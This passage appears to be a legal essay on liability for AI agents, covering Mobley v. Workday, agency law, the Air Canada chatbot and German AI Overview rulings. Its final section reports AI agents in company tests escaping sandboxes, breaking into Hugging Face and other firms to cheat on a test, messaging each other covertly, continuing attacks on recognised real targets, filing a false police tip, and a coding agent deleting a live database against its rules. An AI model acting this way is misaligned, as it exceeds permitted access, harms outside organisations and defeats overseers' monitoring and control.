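Mobley also tried to hold Workday secondarily liable. California law prohibits aiding and abetting an employer's discrimination, but the claim requires both an employer that discriminated and knowledge of the discrimination by the helper. Lin dismissed the claim in 2024 because Mobley had identified neither. When California claims returned in a different form in June 2026, she let them proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 decision about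 a company that carried out medical screenings of job applicants. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability.

### Where the case stands

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people over 40 can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applications since September 2020 that meet three conditions. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. Finally, either the employer must have received that result, or Workday must have rejected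 the applicant automatically.

Workday replied that nobody could meet these conditions because its software does not recommend anyone. But its Candidate Skills Match feature compares a CV with a job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation even if a person at the employer made the final choice. An applicant screened only on criteria the employer had picked would not belong to the collective, since Workday would then be no different from a spreadsheet. At this stage the plaintiffs had to meet a standard close to plausibility, so the order is weak evidence of who will win.

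More than 15,000 people have joined, but the age claim is vulnerable. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants claim disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts outside California agree. A judge ruled against Workday on this and in July refused to let it appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Ninth Circuit could still side with Workday later, but the race claim would survive because it rests on another statute.

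Federal policy has also changed since the EEOC supported Mobley. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an April 2025 executive order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, as Maatman and colleagues point out, which makes suits like this one more important.

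The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

- Two different companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.
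- Recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge whether Workday was an agent only job by job.
- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that any of the features scored them.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The second argument threatens the plaintiffs' case most. Lin accepted the agent theory on the assumption that Workday's software took part in decisions, and evidence that recruiters ignored the scores would undercut that assumption. The comparison of outcomes is less persuasive. The plaintiffs cite more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*,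 attributes these figures to a Workday witness. At that rate, most applicants would report rejection or silence from either group of employers, whether or not the tools were biased.

Better evidence exists, but the plaintiffs have had trouble getting it. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data, so the plaintiffs cannot demand it from Workday, though some customers have told them to ask Workday for it. The data obtained so far does not include age, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse it, and Workday now objects to that omission. A vendor can therefore be directly liable in principle while hundreds of its customers hold the evidence needed to prove it. Lin will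 hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### What makes someone a legal agent

The word "agent" in these statutes comes from agency law, which is much older. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of that law, describes agency as a consensual relationship in which one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) and subject to the principal's control. Under its definition, quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), the agent also has the power to affect the principal's legal relations. For example, when an estate agent has authority to sign a contract for a seller, the agent's signature binds the seller.

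An agency relationship requires both sides to consent. They don't have to use the word "agency", and a contract that denies the relationship doesn't rule it out. A court found that Prodigy's board leader was its agent despite such a contract. The principal must also have the right to control the agent by giving it instructions during the work, even if it rarely does so.

The agent's power extends only as far as its authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, because of something the principal said or did. The firm that asked for a reconciliation gave no actual authority to cancel anything. By handing over its login, it may have given the supplier reason to trust changes to the firm's own orders, but no reason to think anyone could cancel strangers' orders.

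*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper by Cheong and colleagues, sets out the duties an agent owes the principal in return for this power. The duty of loyalty requires the agent to act only for the principal, make no secret profit and keep confidences. An agent that took commissions from shops and hid them from the user would breach this duty even if the user got a decent price. The duty of care requires the diligence and skill of comparable agents, and more if the agent claims special expertise, so a vendor's advertising could raise the standard it has to meet. The agent must also keep the principal informed of relevant facts.

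These duties protect the principal, so an outsider relies instead on the agent's liability for its own wrongs. If a human bookkeeper had negligently damaged the supplier's property, working for the firm would be no defence.

### Why the vendor qualifies and its software does not

Software does not meet this definition because it cannot consent or owe obligations. A developer can program it to behave dutifully, but Cheong and colleagues point out that this does not create a legal duty. They also consider whether a program could be a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do some of the principal's work. It could not, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of the appointing agent, and a program can do neither.

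Cheong and colleagues imagine a literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch novels to hundreds of publishers. The novelist's legal relationship is with LitAI, and the researchers conclude that the only plausible arrangement makes LitAI the novelist's legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does.

| What the law looks for | AI agent (software) | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to act for the user | Cannot consent | Can consent, expressly or by conduct |
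| User's right of control | Follows instructions, within limits others set | Depends on what the product lets users change or stop |
| Loyalty to the user | Can behave loyally but owes no duty | Can owe the duty, though it has interests of its own |
| Liability for wrongs | None | Full |

Consent is easier to find for LitAI, which offers to represent authors, than for the vendor of a general-purpose agent. A recruiter may use OpenAI's or Meta's software to choose between nurses without either company having agreed to take on hiring. Lin looked at what employers had delegated and did not separately examine whether Workday had consented. She had little need to, since Workday markets its product for recruitment, but a court dealing with Muse or Dots might need to.

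Agency law's control requirement also fits *Mobley* awkwardly. A principal must have the right to control its agent, yet Lin thought the apparent lack of tight control by Workday's customers was a reason to hold Workday separately liable. These positions can be consistent, because a principal can have the right to instruct an agent and still leave it plenty of discretion. But Workday's defence that its customers configure and switch off every feature helps to show the right of control that agency requires, even as it denies the delegation that Lin's theory requires. The statutory idea of an agent may be broader than the ordinary one, in which case *Mobley* would offer less help to people suing under other laws.

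For example, no statute makes "any agent" of the supplier's customer liable for cancelling orders. Calling the vendor the firm's legal agent would stop the vendor from arguing that it only acted for someone else, but the supplier would still have to identify a wrong that the vendor itself committed.

### Divided loyalty

Even if the vendor is the user's legal agent, it may not be a faithful one. Human agents are tempted to serve themselves, and agency law restrains them with the threat of lawsuits and lost reputation. An AI model has no assets or career to lose. Cheong and colleagues argue that its loyalty is divided because it takes instructions from the company that trained it, the company that hosts it, the business that built a product on it and the user. When these instructions conflict, the developer's override the user's on safety and security.

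Some of this divided loyalty is desirable. An agent that obeyed only its user would carry out illegal orders, and the paper borrows the term "AI henchmen" for such systems. Human agents have no duty to obey illegal orders, so refusing to help with fraud does not breach the duty of loyalty. But an instruction to favour the vendor's own shop serves the vendor at the user's expense. The paper groups safety rules and commercial rules together as sources of divided loyalty, but the law can distinguish them by whose interest each rule serves.

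Users may also find the duties hard to enforce. Parties can modify many of them by contract, and vendors commonly use their terms of service to require arbitration, exclude class actions and cap damages. Most AI vendors also face nothing like the professional discipline that a lawyer faces for disloyalty, whatever the contract says.

Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design agents to avoid. They think applying it directly to software is a mistake. They would enforce limits on an agent's authority partly through APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. An online shop's API, for example, can accept orders and reject every other request, whatever the agent tries. They find that computer science has no real counterpart to the duty of loyalty, and propose adding loyalty to the values that developers train into models. They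 also want agents to explain their actions well enough that users can prevent or reverse mistakes.

Desai and Riedl's approach could have saved the supplier's orders, since a properly restricted interface would have refused the cancellations. But it does not settle who pays when the interface is flawed. Agency law has always partly served to protect outsiders, as Cheong and colleagues stress, and a better specification does not compensate an outsider who has already lost $40,000. The two papers address different questions, and a legislature could adopt Desai and Riedl's design goals while holding the vendor liable when it misses them.

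### Treating the program like an employee

Other scholars would hold a company liable for its AI agent roughly as employers are liable for their staff, under the rule called *respondeat superior*. Anat Lior (2019) defends this analogy, and Gabison and Xian similarly suggest combining negligence with vicarious liability. The rule helps an injured outsider because the employer's own care is no defence. A company that profits from delegating work would pay for the accidents that come with it, and could spread the cost over all its customers.

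The obstacle is still that a program cannot commit a legal wrong for which the company could be liable. Judge Lin did not face this problem in *Mobley* because the anti-discrimination statutes bind agents directly, and the agent was Workday itself.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), suggest that courts avoid this problem by applying an objective standard to what the program did, without looking for a state of mind, and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. A reasonable bookkeeper who discovered that she could change other customers' orders plainly would not have cancelled 300 of them, so under this standard the program's conduct would count as careless.

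Comparing an agent with a reasonable person works well when the agent does a familiar human job, but less well when no person could do the job the same way. For example, an agent might check a million records overnight and get ten wrong. A reasonable person would have made more errors, but would never have attempted the task. A court would have to choose between comparing the agent with a human and comparing it with other agents, and the second comparison resembles product liability.

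The analogy also leaves open who the employer is. The firm assigned the task, but the vendor designed the worker, runs it and can retrain it. When one business lends an employee to another, courts have often asked which of them controlled the work that caused the harm. For the cancelled orders, that test points to the vendor, since the firm didn't know what was happening. If the firm had been watching and could have stopped the work, the answer would be less clear, and a court might hold both liable.

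### An extension of the customer or a separate listener

Judges have also had to decide how separate a vendor is from the business using its software in cases under California's 1967 wiretap law. The law lets people sue for $5,000 per violation when a third party secretly listens to their conversation, but a party to the conversation cannot be liable for eavesdropping on it. When a business uses a vendor's software to record or analyse conversations with its customers, the outcome can depend on whether the vendor counts as part of the business or as a third party.

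In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), visitors to the website of Noom, a weight-loss company, complained that software from a vendor called FullStory had recorded their clicks and keystrokes. Magistrate Judge Beeler, who later ruled on Workday's documents, held that FullStory was an extension of Noom. FullStory supplied a tool, like a tape recorder, that Noom could use to record its own dealings with visitors. The plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the data for its own purposes.

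Lin took a stricter view in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025). The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon, which used a Google AI product that could talk to callers, transcribe the calls and suggest replies to human staff. Google argued that it merely supplied a tool. Lin let the case proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it did.

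The two tests give different answers for a cloud agent that chats with a hotel clerk to arrange a booking. The user is a party to the chat, but the vendor's servers process every line. The vendor is probably an extension of the user under *Noom* if it uses the chat only to complete the booking, but it could be a third party under *Ambriz* if it is able to train its next model on the clerk's words. The encrypted version of Muse would help Meta most under the *Ambriz* capability test, if Meta really could not read the conversation.

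*Noom* penalises only vendors that exploit what they hear, but the clerk can't see what happens to the conversation afterwards. *Ambriz* makes a claim easier to prove, but it also exposes vendors that have done nothing with the data to liability. Most cloud vendors could technically read what passes through their servers, so a court that gave no weight to contractual limits would treat nearly all of them as eavesdroppers.

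Becoming the user's legal agent would not necessarily protect the vendor either. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked a lawyer to listen on an extension telephone while she spoke to her husband, and the California Supreme Court held that the husband could sue the lawyer under the wiretap law. The lawyer did not become a party to the call by listening at the woman's request. A vendor that invokes agency law to enter websites with its user's permission, as Wu's presumption would allow, could therefore take on an agent's liabilities without gaining all of its user's privileges.

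### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would put some of this law into a federal statute by giving vendors duties similar to those of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee or lawyer who is legally required to put another person's interests first. These duties would apply whether or not the vendor had consented to be anyone's legal agent, and consent is the hardest element of agency to establish for a general-purpose product. They would also protect users better than the ordinary duties of agency if vendors could not remove them through terms of service.

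These duties suit disputes between a user and a vendor, such as those over a hidden commission or the resale of private messages. They protect outsiders much less, because a fiduciary owes loyalty to the person it serves. Mobley was not Workday's customer, and the supplier was not a customer of the agent vendor. A vendor could be entirely loyal to an employer and still provide a screening tool that rejects applicants over 40, if the tool was trained on the employer's past hiring decisions and those favored younger applicants.

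## Air Canada and Google: automated statements treated as the company's own

An injured person does not need to rely on agency law if a court treats the software's output as the company's own words. A Canadian tribunal did this with Air Canada's chatbot in 2024, and a Munich court did the same with Google's search summaries in 2026. But both products made statements on behalf of the company that ran them, whereas an AI agent usually makes them on behalf of its user.

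### A chatbot's advice on bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the site's chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

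Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

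Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his paraphrase, though commentators often attribute it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

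Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on a page of its website. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust that page more than the chatbot, and no duty to check one against the other. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms failed because it never submitted them. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

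The decision has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and Rivers decided it on written submissions. His reasoning on negligence is also brief. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care but named no precaution it should have taken, so he seems to have treated the wrong answer as enough to establish negligence.

Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave fuller reasons in May 2026. A chatbot on a cosmetic practice's website had described the two doctors who ran the practice as specialists in plastic surgery, a title neither held. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the case with *Moffatt* because the court also refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. The practice argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it using only accurate text from the practice.

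The court replied that the practice had enough control over the chatbot, since it had easily got the false answers blocked after a complaint. The court also held the practice responsible for its contractor's work. The consumer association that brought the case sued only the practice, so the court did not have to decide whether the contractor was liable too. The ruling was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the practice could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

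### What Google wrote about two publishers

The Munich case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone typed the name of a publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes two overviews that this search produced in January 2026. Both began with "yes" and accused the publisher and a related company of luring customers into subscriptions, changing names to avoid detection and billing for services after phone calls that never took place. They also linked both companies to unrelated businesses and advised readers on what to do.

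The first source cited, a law firm's warning about another business, mentioned neither publisher. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, but a similar overview appeared eight days later.

German law distinguishes direct from indirect responsibility for such statements, as Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains. A search engine that only helps people find other sites is indirectly responsible, and has to act only after notice of an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026 the Munich court held Google directly responsible, for several reasons:

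- The AI had written the overviews in its own words and structure, from the opening "yes" to the closing advice.
- Some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
- Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting their owners.
- Earlier rulings had spared search engines a general duty to check because the internet would be unusable without them. People can use it perfectly well without AI summaries.
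- The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked sites over claims those sites had never made.

The court therefore also denied Google the EU exemption for hosts.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could find out the truth. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that readers can understand without the article. The overviews could also be understood on their own, and they carried no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

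The court issued an interim injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers did not have to prove fault to get the injunction, and the court awarded no damages. Google maintains that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google said it would appeal.

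The judgment also leaves room for a milder rule, under which Google would have to check a particular overview only after a complaint. The court suggested this possibility but didn't need to decide it because the publishers had complained. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this could matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement it was. A company under such a rule would resemble a host, except that it would have to investigate complaints that a host could set aside as unclear.

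### A different answer in Berlin

Four days later, another German court rejected a claim over the same Google feature (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had objected that Google's AI named cheaper imitations of its perfumes and linked to the sellers. The court held that Google was not using the company's trade marks itself. It reasoned that users would understand the AI's answers as a new format for search results, and that Google neither steered their content nor presented it as its own.

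SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the rulings are compatible. The Berlin answers largely matched the linked pages, while the Munich overviews added claims that were not in those pages. Trade mark law also requires that a company use the mark in its own commercial communication, which is a narrower test than whether it made a statement.

These differences explain the results but not all of the reasoning. The Munich court stressed that only Google could influence the algorithms, whereas the Berlin court thought Google had no decisive influence on what the AI wrote. Vetrugno concludes from the Munich ruling and three others that a company "now owns what that system says" whenever it puts a generative system between itself and the public. That goes too far while the courts disagree about control. The safer conclusion is that a company is not a conduit when its system composes a statement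 and the company presents it as its own.

### When the agent speaks for someone else

An agent vendor often fits only half of that description. When an agent emails a supplier from the user's account, the vendor's system writes the message, but the supplier sees it as coming from the user.

The vendor is closer to Air Canada's position when its agent reports back to the user. Suppose Muse wrongly tells a user that a ticket is refundable, and the user buys it. Meta would have given its own customer bad information, as Air Canada did. The user's claim would still be subject to Meta's terms of service, which Meta, unlike Air Canada, would presumably submit as evidence.

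*Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling suggest that liability for an agent's messages to outsiders falls first on the user, at least if the user is a business. A plumbing company that lets an agent answer its customers has chosen to speak through software, just as Air Canada did. German law can hold a business responsible for work it delegates even if it had little say in how the other company did it. *Trust is not enough* describes a Federal Court of Justice ruling about a business that paid Google to advertise its products. The deciding factor was the influence the business could and should have secured. Unlike a consumer, a large company can negotiate such influence over an agent vendor.

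The Munich court's reasons point more towards the vendor, which, like Google, controls the system and can often compare a message with its sources. In the earlier example, the vendor's system made up the plumber's fraud conviction, just as Google's system made up the false statements in the Munich case. The plumber, unlike the publishers, can also try to sue the user, so a court has less need to hold the vendor liable. But the user asked only for a warning and is much less able than the vendor to prevent another false statement. A court could reasonably hold both the vendor and the user responsible.

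### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Contract law already has rules for software that acts for its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. An "electronic agent" under the Act is a program or other automated means that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, it is not a legal agent. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it.

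Suppose a user asks for 10 boxes of printer paper and the agent orders 100. The contract is between the user and the shop, and the agent's vendor is not a party to it, so the user would ordinarily have to pay for all 100. The user might not have to if the shop knew that the agent was exceeding its instructions. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that communicate the limits of an agent's authority. A shop whose system had received a limit of 10 boxes would struggle to argue that the user had agreed to 100.

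The Act also lets individuals avoid some transactions made by mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as a right to avoid a transaction if the individual had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, but the wording of section 10 is narrower. It covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 at a shop's automated checkout. The individual must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. It is unclear whether this right applies if the user's own agent makes the mistake.

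| What happens | User's position towards the shop | User's claim against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| User confirms an order for 100 boxes | Must pay | Weak |
| User types 100 by mistake and gets no chance to correct it | An individual may be able to cancel | Weak, unless the agent should have asked |
| Agent turns 10 into 100 without asking | Probably must pay, unless a court reads section 10 broadly | Stronger, subject to the vendor's terms |
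| Agent exceeds a limit that the shop received | Has a good argument against paying for the excess | Little loss to recover |

When an individual cancels, the loss moves to the shop, which did not choose the agent and may have to take back 100 boxes. The vendor bears the loss only if the user or the shop has a separate claim against it. Vendors' terms commonly disclaim responsibility for purchases, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might find a term that puts all responsibility on the user too unfair to enforce. Such terms also cannot remove the right to cancel. Vendors therefore also use confirmation prompts, spending limits and logs. A confirmation prompt can prevent mistakes, but it also makes the user responsible for any they overlook.

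Contract law thus treats the vendor much like an intermediary if the agent buys in the user's name. But under ordinary agency law, someone who buys for another person without saying so is personally liable on the contract, so a shop could have demanded that Perplexity pay for the "Buy with Pro" orders it placed through its own accounts.

### Whose agent is it?

*AI and Liability* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that an AI agent is an agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it as one. A company is liable for errors by writers it employs and is bound by contracts that its human agents sign in its name. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace people with software even when the software did worse work.

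Schneier and Sanders accept that liability could be very expensive for Google. They estimate that Google produces about 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year. The calculation assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure is probably lower. They also acknowledge that most errors are harmless, but they would welcome a rule that forced Google to make harmful ones very rare. Grünecker worries that such a rule would lead companies to block too much.

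Their principle fits Air Canada well, because the airline put the chatbot on its own website to deal with its own customers. The principle is harder to apply to a personal agent, because "deploys" could describe either the user who gives the agent a task or the vendor that runs it. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases that users don't want. They doubt that anyone would trust the system otherwise. That is a good commercial reason for vendors to cover such losses, but it does not show that the law already requires them to.

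The comparison with human workers does not settle the question either, because it is unclear whether the small firm or the vendor should count as the employer of the agent that cancelled the supplier's orders. If the vendor is more like an outside bookkeeping company, it would ordinarily be responsible for the agent's mistake, just as a bookkeeping company is responsible for its employees' mistakes.

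## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents that no user had ordered

In mid-2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, although no customer had asked them to do anything. People who argue over whether an agent belongs to its user or its vendor assume that it has a user, but here each company had built the models and set them to work itself. Neither could point to a customer if a victim sued, though the victim would still struggle to fit the events into an existing legal claim.

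### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked on virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around this restriction and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for a way to cheat on the test.

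The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, and copied private test material into a public dataset. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. In a later update, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, after finding the credentials exposed online. OpenAI's customers lost no data, so the harm outside the company fell on organisations that had no part in the test.

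OpenAI had some warning. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other in a shared software store. In early July the agents' activity knocked that store out of service. Security staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI also ran the tests without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. It already monitored models' written reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests.

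After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the model most responsible, isolated its test computers more strictly and extended monitoring to tests of this kind. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to models for strengthening its defences, but did not mention any financial help.

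### Anthropic's tests and the false police tip

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. All happened during hacking exercises that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, Irregular. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

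- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, and in none did the attack stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
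- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the break-ins. The two it could reach had not noticed them. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. A misconfigured test had let OpenAI models reach the internet, and a fictional target again shared its name with a real website. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, all in the same partner's tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

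In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but in a September reassessment it called the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. Its researchers had edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still attacked. That result makes the misconfiguration a less complete explanation and suggests a careful company would need to supervise the model as well as check the network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such measure, a program that blocks an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

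On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, without any hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. Writing as a witness, the model reported having seen "someone matching the description" near the street in question, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

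The police system marked the 18 July tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs only on 28 September. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring detects such behaviour. The tip did little harm, but one that named a real person might have led detectives to visit that person.

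### The deleted database at PocketOS

An incident in April produced similar headlines about an AI gone rogue, but it began with a customer's task. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it hit a problem with a credential. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, which also deleted the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, with no prompt for a person to confirm it.

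At least four companies could have prevented the loss or made it less likely.

| Company | Role | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | User | Keep a token that could delete live data out of the agent's reach |
| Cursor's maker | Vendor | Make the tool ask before a destructive step |
| Anthropic | Developer | Train the model to follow written safety rules more reliably |
| Cloud provider | Host of the data | Require a second confirmation, and keep backups apart |

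An intermediary defence is at least arguable here. The cloud provider has the strongest one, because it carried out a deletion request that came with a valid token. Cursor's maker could argue that PocketOS chose the task and left the token unsecured. PocketOS would answer that it never asked for a deletion and had given the agent explicit safety rules, much as the small firm never asked anyone to cancel the supplier's orders.

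PocketOS is also a customer, so its contracts would probably settle much of the dispute, including any cap on damages. The third parties are the car rental businesses that depend on its software. They have contracts with PocketOS but probably not with the other three companies, so they would likely claim against PocketOS first. PocketOS would then try to recover from companies whose terms it had accepted.

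Brinsa observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. The distinction matters under the CFAA, which concerns access without authorisation. A deletion made with a token that PocketOS held would be hard to describe as hacking, even though PocketOS had told the agent not to do anything of the kind.

### No customer to point to

Conduits and hosts serve customers, but OpenAI had none when it tested its own models, so it was not acting as either one. Neither Section 230 nor the European exemptions would cover Anthropic's false police tip, because no outsider wrote or requested it.

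The copyright cases lead to the same result. The break-ins at Hugging Face resemble the data that Cablevision's system stored without any customer's request. No user ordered them, so only the operator's conduct can explain them. The three tests for who entered a website gave different answers for Perplexity's shopping agent, but under all three OpenAI entered here, because the activity began on its computers, it controlled the agents, and the agents were working on a task for OpenAI.

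Anthropic's liability is slightly less clear, because Irregular had built the test environments. A victim could claim that both companies were careless, and the two could then dispute how to divide the liability. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but a court would not necessarily read that commitment as an admission of legal fault.

Commercial agents can come close to the same position. If one of OpenAI's Dots harmed a stranger while looking for work by itself, OpenAI could say that the user had chosen to have such an agent, but not that the user had chosen the act.

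### Intent under the CFAA

A company that loses the intermediary defence is liable for what its agents did only if the law treats their actions as a wrong. The CFAA is the obvious statute for a break-in, but the word "intentionally" makes it hard to apply. The closest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information. Other parts of the Act cover damage that an intruder causes recklessly or without fault, but the access must still be intentional. Sending harmful code is also an offence, but only if the sender intends the damage. Civil claims depend on the same wording.

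A company forms an intention through its staff. OpenAI's staff intended their models to attack software inside a test. OpenAI's account contains no sign that anyone wanted the models to enter Hugging Face. Anthropic's testers ordered break-ins, but at fictional companies on machines they believed were part of the exercise.

Hugging Face could cite the warnings in late May as evidence of intent, because much of American law treats someone who knows that a result is practically certain as intending it. However, the OpenAI team that saw unauthorised internet access in May knew of a security failure, not of a coming attack on a particular company. That knowledge might support a finding of recklessness if the right people had it, but recklessness does not meet the CFAA's requirement of intentional access.

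The best evidence of intent is in the agents' logs. While preparing to use a leaked credential at Hugging Face, one agent produced the words "This is arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. If an employee had written that sentence in a notebook, it would help a prosecutor prove intent, and the employer might be liable too. But in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit read the CFAA as punishing persons and treated the agent as a tool, so on that reading the log cannot establish the required state of mind.

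The false tip shows the same gap in ordinary criminal law. Laws against false police reports generally apply to someone who knows the information is false. A person who typed that message would have known she had seen nobody, but Anthropic's staff did not learn that the message existed until ten weeks later.

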